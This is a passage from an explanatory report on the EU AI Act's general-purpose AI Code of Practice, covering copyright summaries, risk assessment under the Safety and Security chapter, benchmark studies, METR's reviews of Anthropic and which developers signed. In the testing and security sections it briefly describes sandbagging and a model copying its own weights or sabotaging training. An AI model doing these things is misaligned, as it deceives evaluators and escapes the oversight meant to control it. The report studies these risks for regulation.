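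Many rightsholders could not learn from even a perfect summary whether a provider used their content, because a small website would usually fall outside the top 10 percent of domains. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. If a provider refuses, the rightsholder may have to go to court to find out.

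Developers reply that their choice of data helps make their models better than competitors'. Microsoft and Google argued during the drafting of the Code that detailed disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Another argument, which is legal and which the Commission accepts, is that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" in Article 53. Biga adds that copyright still protects creators against infringing output, and that controlling training data may not be the most effective way to help them.

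These are good reasons not to require a list of every work, but weaker reasons for leaving out the domain list, because the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it settled on the top 10 percent. The template calls for domain names and gives "example.com" as the format, although a developer might argue that categories are enough because the Commission's notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form". The AI Office could press developers for the domain names without any change in the law. In August 2026 the Commission sent developers its first formal demands for information, including on copyright compliance, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

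### What courts and legislators would have to settle

The Commission can revise the template and choose opt-out methods, but only the courts can decide whether the exception for text and data mining covers training AI models. *Like Company v Google*, a case before the Court of Justice, concerns Google's Gemini chatbot and a Hungarian publisher's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered to the Court on 3 November, argues that training involves copying protected works but that the exception can cover it. The Court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

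The Court may not answer the question at all. Szpunar considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A rightsholder who cannot find out what a developer used may therefore struggle to get a ruling on whether the use was lawful. A domain list would help, although it would not prove that the developer used a particular article.

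The case also concerns chatbots that look up articles while answering a question. Szpunar treats this separately from training, as an online use of press publications. The template generally leaves out material retrieved this way because Article 53 covers only content used for training. Publishers therefore cannot rely on the summaries to find out about this use.

Another legal question is how far EU copyright law applies to training outside the EU. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, providers should follow the copyright policy wherever they train their models. But a recital cannot make copying in California an infringement of EU copyright. Szpunar also examines this territorial question in his opinion.

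The EU would need new legislation to make developers disclose the individual works they used, to presume that a developer used a work unless it proves otherwise, or to make developers pay for works whose owners have not opted out. Parliament called for new rules in March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026), but it cannot propose a law itself.

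The Commission has since consulted on copyright reform, aiming to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to use protected content. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that these aims conflict, and that individual licences mostly benefit the largest developers and rightsholders. It proposes a collective payment system tied to model training. The AI developer Mistral has also called for a European levy to pay for content.

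## How signatories assess and limit systemic risk

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments cover planning, testing, safeguards, and reports to the AI Office before and after a release.

Suppose the model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier examples is its developer's first model with systemic risk. The developer has signed the chapter, notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 September.

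| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Plans for developing and releasing models | Risk tiers, planned safeguards and responsibilities | The company's management, under its own approval rules |
| Risk identification | Research, past incidents, information from the AI Office | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios | The developer, though four risks are compulsory |
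| Risk analysis | Scenarios, test results, outside research | An estimate of each risk | The developer, usually with results from outside evaluators |
| Acceptance decision | Estimates, risk tiers, a safety margin | A decision to proceed or hold back | The developer |
| Safeguards | Risks that are too high, likely attackers | Safety and security measures, then a new assessment | The developer |
| Model Report | Results and reasons from the earlier steps | A report to the AI Office | The developer; the AI Office does not have to approve the release |
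| Incident reporting | User reports, news, police reports | Reports to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The developer judges whether its model played a part |

### The Framework

The developer starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The developer must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission (by 1 March) and at least two weeks before the release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

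In the Framework, the developer defines risk tiers, describes the safeguards each would require, and forecasts when its models will reach the next tier. It also explains whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in its decisions about models. It sets trigger points during training for quick and often automated tests. A trigger could be a fourfold increase in training computation, or the day staff start using the model.

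The chapter does not name the person who must make the final decision. It presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if:

- a board committee oversees risk management
- the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates
- another executive, who does not run that work, monitors the process
- an internal auditor or similar body checks that the process is adequate.

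The developer reviews the Framework at least once a year after the release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate. In each review it must record any time it broke its own Framework, and why. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a sample Framework that labels each part with the measure of the Code it comes from (METR, 2025).

### Identifying risks

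Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack more harmful. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
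- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes these four risks as a mandatory floor, because the developer must also look for others. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. The developer then narrows what it finds to the risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

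This leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Suppose it expects people to use the model as a companion and worries about their mental health, another of the chapter's examples. Weaker chatbots can harm vulnerable users too, so the developer might decide that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop it. It would still have to describe its identification process to the AI Office. Hacker and colleagues note that the four compulsory risks barely mention fundamental rights, except under manipulation. Whether a developer addresses most risks to those rights therefore depends on this kind of judgement.

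For each risk on its list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for biological weapons might involve a small group with basic laboratory training that uses the model for several months to plan an attack. The chapter does not specify how many scenarios to write or how detailed they must be, but the scenarios influence the tests, which must reflect what the people in each scenario could do.

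### Testing the model

The chapter gives an engineer planning tests for biological-weapons risk more guidance than Article 55 does. The tests must be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. The chapter lists several acceptable methods, including sets of questions and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. The developer must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

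Where appropriate, testers should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that trained refusals do not hide what it can do. They must be as skilled at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario, for example by giving it tools or training it further. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The chapter does not specify a number of attempts, but asking each question once would probably not be enough if the attackers could spend months rephrasing theirs.

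The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design them and analyse the results. It also suggests qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field.

The developer combines the results with other information, such as past incidents and interviews with experts, and estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word such as "moderate".

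### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For the four compulsory risks, the developer must use measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose the developer places a biological-weapons tier at the point where the model doubles the share of novices who can complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks. It runs a trial with 200 novices, half of them with access to the model. Of those with access, 30 succeed, compared with 20 of the others. The success rate is 1.5 times as high with the model, which is below the tier. But the trial is small, and the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of statistical uncertainty, runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and a benefit above the tier.

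The decision then depends on the safety margin. The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. A cautious developer would treat the model as having reached the tier, because the interval includes a doubling. Another might apply a 20 percent margin, act only when the central estimate reaches 1.6, and conclude that the model is still below the tier.

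The developer may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or by delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

### Safety and security measures

If the developer decides the model has reached the tier, it could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them and suit the way the developer distributes the model. For example, a filter on the developer's servers doesn't apply when people download the weights and run the model themselves.

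A safeguard can also fail without the company noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's report, describes a gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

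Other measures protect the weights from theft. The developer sets a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The model counts as a possible insider because it might copy its own weights or sabotage training. The developer must also include any other attackers it expects, which could include foreign governments, although the chapter does not name them.

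To meet the goal, the developer keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them, restricts access to them and checks the backgrounds of staff who have access. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

### The Model Report

The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. In it, the developer explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on a filter, one such condition might be that someone finds a reliable way around it.

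The report also contains:

- the results of all relevant evaluations and how the developer conducted them
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- any available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality
- the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months.

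The AI Office can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a less reassuring cause, such as refusals or a software error. The developer can withhold parts of the report from the Office only if national security law requires it.

If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, which means by 22 September for a model released on 1 September. It must still supply an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The AI Office may therefore have to supervise a model already on sale for up to three weeks without the detailed test results.

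The developer has to update the report if something seriously weakens its justification. If the cause is the developer's own change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

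### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for the first report on a serious incident depends on the type of harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

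The time to report runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely. If it learns on 4 October that attackers used its model to cause lasting damage to a power grid, it must report by 6 October. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must submit a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of the resolution.

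Signatories must also search for incidents in sources such as police reports, news and social media, because a company that never looked would rarely become aware of one. Under the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to delay.

Microsoft asked the drafters to drop the duty to report near-misses. The final text sets no separate deadline for reporting them. But a developer may have to review its Framework or update its Model Report after a near-miss, and incident reports must include any related pattern of near-misses.

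The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover reports on models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

### When outsiders must test the model

The developer must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or an early search found nobody qualified. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. With another 20 business days for the tests, the developer in the example would have to publish its call by 7 July, and probably earlier in practice. If nobody suitable responds, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

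An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Presumably it can still accept a fee, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk they evaluate and adequate information security. There may be few organisations that meet all these requirements, an objection Microsoft raised during the drafting.

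After release, the developer gives an "adequate number" of outside evaluators, chosen using published criteria, free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on their tests without permission, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### Models that are similarly safe to an earlier one

Suppose the developer releases a smaller, cheaper model in 2028. It can treat this model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

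- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The earlier model, which the chapter calls the safe reference model, must either have gone through the full assessment or have reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. If the model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

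The exemption saves the developer a lot of work, because it needs no outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give outsiders free access to study it after the release. This is sensible for a model that adds nothing dangerous, but the rule has two weaknesses. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have been assessed in the way the chapter requires. Small gains could also add up, because the chapter appears to let a developer use each accepted model as the reference for the next. If ten successive models each scored 1 percent higher than the last, the tenth would be about 10 percent above the original. The wide safety margin that the developer must leave for uncertainty limits this problem but does not rule it out.

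### What common benchmarks cover

Comparing benchmark scores is useful only if the benchmarks test dangerous abilities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Matteo Prandi and colleagues examined how far common benchmarks do this. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five widely used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions, and left out tests of coding and mathematics. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.

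Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

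| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research and development | 0 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Many of these were ordinary exam questions, because the researchers counted a wrong answer about a fact as a hallucination.

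The researchers also grouped the results under the four compulsory risks. They put coverage at 88.2% for harmful manipulation and at no more than 1.7% for each of the others. The 88.2% is misleading because it includes questions on hallucination and bias. Questions about manipulation itself make up only 0.3% of the total.

A developer therefore could not base a credible Model Report on these six benchmarks alone. But the study does not show that developers fail to test for dangerous capabilities. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the study did not include those tests. The researchers also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations. Their list has 13 capabilities, while the final Code has 14, including the capability to cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights.

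### Newer tests and their limits

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four compulsory risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. Models may have been trained on the public questions, so the researchers left answers to the original wording out of the scores and used reworded versions and longer workplace simulations instead.

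They scored each model in two ways, using its average result on each item and then its worst. The worst-result scores were 14 to 37 points lower. The gap matters for a risk such as biological weapons, where an attacker can keep rephrasing a request and may need only one useful answer.

Users of the researchers' website can also choose how much a model's general capability should count:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

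Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability and w is the weight given to capability. A capable and careful model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a weaker, less careful one s = 30 and c = 20. When w is 0, they score 80 and 30. When w is 1, they score 40 and 80, so the weaker model looks safer because it can do less. Both weightings are reasonable, but a single safety grade doesn't show which one was used.

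Emmerson and colleagues do not treat their scores as a measure of legal compliance. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, and the rate was lowest for manipulation among the four risks. In a survey of 21 users, only ten reported understanding what the scores do not represent.

Fixed tests also stop being useful when models become too good at them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have reached this point, according to the commentary on its risk report. Evaluators now rely more on evidence from inside the company to assess this capability.

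### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a detailed argument that risk is acceptable. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, rests on numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide from the company and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic wrote the report under its own safety policy, so the reviews of it do not assess compliance with the Code.

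METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

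Under the Code, that difference could matter more than the shared conclusion. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, the justification weakens with each improvement. A signatory would have to list increased capability in its Model Report as a condition under which its argument would fail. An argument that rests mainly on safeguards might remain valid for the next model.

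The three reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

METR had raised a similar objection before. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that this risk was low. However, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

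METR had much better access for the November review. Six of its staff had been able to use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team since mid-October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

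METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. People with more access do not necessarily agree on how large a risk is, and the AI Office may have the same difficulty even with an unredacted Model Report.

### How much the chapter goes beyond company practice

The chapter is partly based on what developers already did or had promised to do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

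This weakens the claim that the drafters invented most of the measures. It is weaker evidence of what companies do, because a company can describe a practice in a policy and carry it out badly. Stelling and colleagues state that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. They also studied a draft with 16 safety commitments, which the drafters later reduced to ten.

Company practice also affects how demanding the final chapter is. The chapter defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. Many measures require the state of the art, which must go beyond best practice. A developer that introduces a better test can therefore raise expectations for its competitors. If all developers are slow to improve their methods, the AI Office has to look to outside research for a higher standard.

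### Who should set the limits

The main objection to the chapter is that a company with a commercial interest in releasing a model also decides how much risk is acceptable. In the laboratory trial, one developer set its tier at a doubling of the novices' success rate. A competitor might set its tier at a 25% increase. If both models produced the trial's central estimate of a 50% increase, the competitor's model would reach its tier and the first developer's would not, though both companies could be following the chapter.

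A developer can also change its tiers. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. Such a change can be an improvement if the developer has learned that the old threshold measured the wrong thing. But a developer may also be tempted to relax a threshold that its next model is about to reach. Under the Code, the developer must explain every change to its Framework in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office.

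*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving companies too little guidance on turning risk tiers into a working system. The criticism is fair, but the paper overstates the Code's requirements by including quantitative risk indicators among them, since the final text accepts a purely qualitative estimate of risk.

The usual reply is that fixed thresholds would become outdated quickly, as tests written into the Act would have. Developers might also train their models to do well or badly on one prescribed test. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they expected even their more flexible text to need regular revision.

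This is a strong argument against fixed test scores, but a weaker one against a common limit on harm. The Commission could, for example, set a maximum acceptable probability that a model contributes to an attack with mass casualties, and let developers change their tests as methods improve. But nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably, so a developer could choose assumptions that put its model just below the limit, and the AI Office would have trouble proving it wrong.

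One proposal is to create a public taxonomy of safety decisions instead of setting a fixed limit. Developers would keep their own tiers but describe their decisions in shared categories, which could include unrestricted release, release to vetted users, delay for more testing and withdrawal. Each entry could also give the risk, the tier and the main type of evidence. Outsiders could then see whether two developers had treated similar results differently, or whether one had become more lenient over time.

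A taxonomy would not show whether a decision was right, and developers might choose the most flattering category. Some details, such as the exact weakness of a biological safeguard, would have to stay secret. But the AI Office already receives most of the necessary information in Model Reports, so developers would probably have little extra work.

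## Which developers signed the Code, which did not, and what signing changes

Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the list.

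### Who is on the list

The other full signatories include IBM, Cohere, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a company can sign at any time, even if it is only a potential future provider. A company without a systemic-risk model can also sign the safety chapter, but it must name the models it will apply the measures to.

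The list of signatories has become shorter. Euronews reported about 26 companies on the first list, dated 1 August 2025. The European Commission's page showed 28 full signatories by 17 April 2026, but only 21 by 1 August 2026. Eight were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

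The Commission's page gives no reason for the change. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the eight names disappeared before 2 August, when the Commission could start imposing fines, so some companies may have left to avoid being held to the Code. Others may have concluded that they would never provide a GPAI model. Some may also still be signatories, because the Commission lists only those that agree to be named. None of the eight is a frontier developer, so their disappearance is little evidence of how the largest companies view the Code.

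*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article from early 2026, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as major Chinese companies that had not signed. These three were not on the September list, nor were ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Some of these companies have nevertheless published training summaries, so they are not ignoring the Act entirely.

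### Why companies signed or refused

In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the Code if the AI Board approved the text. It presented the Code as close to what it already did, citing its Preparedness Framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities) and the reports it publishes with major models. It also called for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups, and promoted its plans for data centres and other projects in Europe. A year later, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI gave a more commercial reason, saying that clear rules give companies "the certainty to keep building".

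Anthropic also wrote that the Frameworks required by the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. But it wanted the Code to stay flexible, because it had revised its own policy several times in less than two years and the industry was still working out how to assess some of the risks. Both companies had many of the necessary processes in place before they signed, so signing meant less work for them than for a developer starting from nothing.

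Google was more reluctant. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned about "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The concern about approvals is less clear than the others, since the AI Office does not approve releases under the Code. Google may have meant that outside testing and reports could delay a launch.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July 2025 that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

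xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signing one chapter did not free it from the duties behind the other two.

Meta rejected the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta had already made this complaint about the second draft. A company that considers a measure excessive can still use another method and defend that method.

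Meta and xAI do not object to voluntary safety commitments in general. In September 2026, both signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls, together with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That pact is part of a self-regulatory approach, whereas the Code, though also voluntary, is tied to duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. This may make companies more cautious about what they promise.

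### The two routes to compliance

A signatory carries out the Code's measures, keeps the records and, if it has a model with systemic risk, sends the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. If the AI Office questioned a signatory's tests for biological-weapons risk, it would therefore probably start with the safety chapter's requirements for testers and methods, rather than with an argument about what "state of the art" means in Article 55.

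The Commission says that signing the Code gives developers more legal certainty than showing compliance in other ways. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* cautions that this certainty is limited, because adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A non-signatory has more to work out for itself. Under the scope guidelines of the European Commission (2025), it would proceed roughly as follows:

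1. It chooses its own way of meeting each duty in Article 53 and, if its model has systemic risk, Article 55.
2. It reports those measures to the AI Office.
3. It explains why they are sufficient, for example with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures.
4. It answers any further questions and may have to give the Office access to test the model.

The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access throughout a model's life cycle. It says the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about later changes to their models. This is a sensible reason to ask more questions, but the prospect of extra requests also puts pressure on companies to sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US administration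 accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The Commission expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report regularly and proactively, either under the Code or, if the provider has not signed, as part of its alternative means of compliance.

### What alternative adequate means could be

The Act does not define "alternative adequate means". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation. The examples below show how a non-signatory might combine these, not what xAI or Meta has submitted.

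| Duty | The Code's method | Possible alternative | What the company would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Model Documentation Form | The company's own technical report and internal records | Where the records cover each item in Annex XI |
| Copyright opt-outs | Crawlers obey robots.txt and other recognised signals | A central register of works that the company excludes from training | How the register captures opt-outs from people who never contacted the company |
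| Evaluation of systemic risks | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | A separate testing team inside the company | Why its results are reliable without outside testers |
| Mitigation of systemic risks | Risk tiers and safeguards in a Framework | The company's existing safety policy | How the policy covers systemic risks that it does not name |

xAI needs alternative means only for Article 53. For the documentation, it could simply complete the Code's form without signing the Transparency chapter, since anyone can download the form. Copyright would be harder because xAI objected to that chapter most strongly. It could still adopt the measures it accepts and replace the others. If it declined to offer an electronic complaints procedure, for example, it would have to show how a rightsholder could otherwise get a mistake corrected.

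xAI's training summary does not solve this problem. The summary fulfils a separate duty, and a company can describe its data accurately while having a poor policy for respecting opt-outs.

Meta needs alternative means of compliance for its documentation and copyright policy, and for Article 55 if it provides a model with systemic risk. If it used only its own staff to test such a model for biological-weapons risk, a gap analysis would show a departure from the Code, which normally requires outside evaluators. Meta could reply, as Microsoft did during the drafting, that recital 114 also allows internal testing. It could support this argument by giving the AI Office the full test results and letting Office staff repeat some of the tests.

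The Commission could reject the argument on the grounds that most of Meta's competitors have committed to outside testing, which makes internal testing alone look less like the state of the art. Audits under the American pact might help Meta, but only if they examined the risks the Act covers.

A gap analysis therefore gives the Code influence over companies that rejected it. Meta does not have to follow the Code's measures, but it can most easily persuade the AI Office that it complies with the Act by explaining each departure from them.

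### Whether signing reduces a fine

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine. The Act does not specify a reduction. In the scope guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, and refers to commitments the provider has implemented. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it could therefore expect little benefit.

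Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion breaches the Act. The maximum fine is €3 billion. If the Commission set the fine at €600 million and then reduced it by 10 percent because the provider had carried out most of its commitments, the provider would save €60 million. The 10 percent is invented, because the Commission has not published a rate.

Signing only part of the Code probably gives only partial protection. xAI could cite its safety commitments in a case about systemic risk, but they would be much less relevant in a case about copyright. Meta could not cite any commitment under the Code, but it could still argue that its own precautions made an infringement less serious, since the Commission also considers gravity.

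### What the law says, what the Commission promised and what has happened

Evidence from the first months of enforcement is limited. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the recipients, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis. Signing therefore does not exempt a company from formal questions.

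Non-signatories received requests too. The Commission has not named the recipients, but *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30. Only 22 companies, including xAI, were on the public list of signatories, so at least nine recipients must have been outside it. It also reports that the copyright requests went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published training summaries. If this is right, the Office chose recipients at least partly by what they had done, not just by whether they had signed.

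The Code also seems to influence how the Office judges non-signatories. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the Office's first requests for information that it expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its "three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026). The Act, however, requires companies to comply with its articles, not with the Code's chapters. The difference would matter to a company that believes a chapter goes beyond the law.

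| Claimed advantage of signing | The Act | The Commission's promise | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof of compliance | Providers may rely on an adequate code | Enforcement focuses on adherence to the Code | Non-signatories apparently have to meet the Code's standards another way |
| Fewer requests for information | No rule | Non-signatories may receive more | Both groups have received requests; the number per company is not public |
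| Smaller fines | The Commission must consider commitments in a code | Implemented commitments may reduce a fine | No GPAI provider has been fined |
| More patience in the first year | No rule | The AI Office assumes good faith | The promise expired on 2 August 2026 |

The promise of patience from the European Commission was worth less than it seemed, because Meta was equally safe from fines during that year.

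Signatories have also faced questions about safety and security incidents. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Signing may still help, since a non-signatory might have faced more demanding questions after the same incidents, but outsiders cannot make that comparison without more information about the requests.

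### Whether signing is the cheaper choice

For a provider without a systemic-risk model, signing is probably the easier option. It has to document its models and adopt a copyright policy whether or not it signs, and the Code supplies a ready-made form for the documentation and a list of measures for the policy. The main exception is a company that strongly objects to one of the copyright measures.

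For a provider of a model with systemic risk, the answer depends on how much it would save by leaving measures out. Suppose outside evaluation of a new model costs €2 million. A company that refuses to sign could test the model itself, but would spend an extra €1 million on a gap analysis and additional requests. If the Commission rejected its approach, it would have to pay for the outside evaluation after all and would lose another €10 million through delays and legal costs. With p as the probability of rejection, the expected costs in millions of euros are:

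signing = 2

refusing = 1 + 12p

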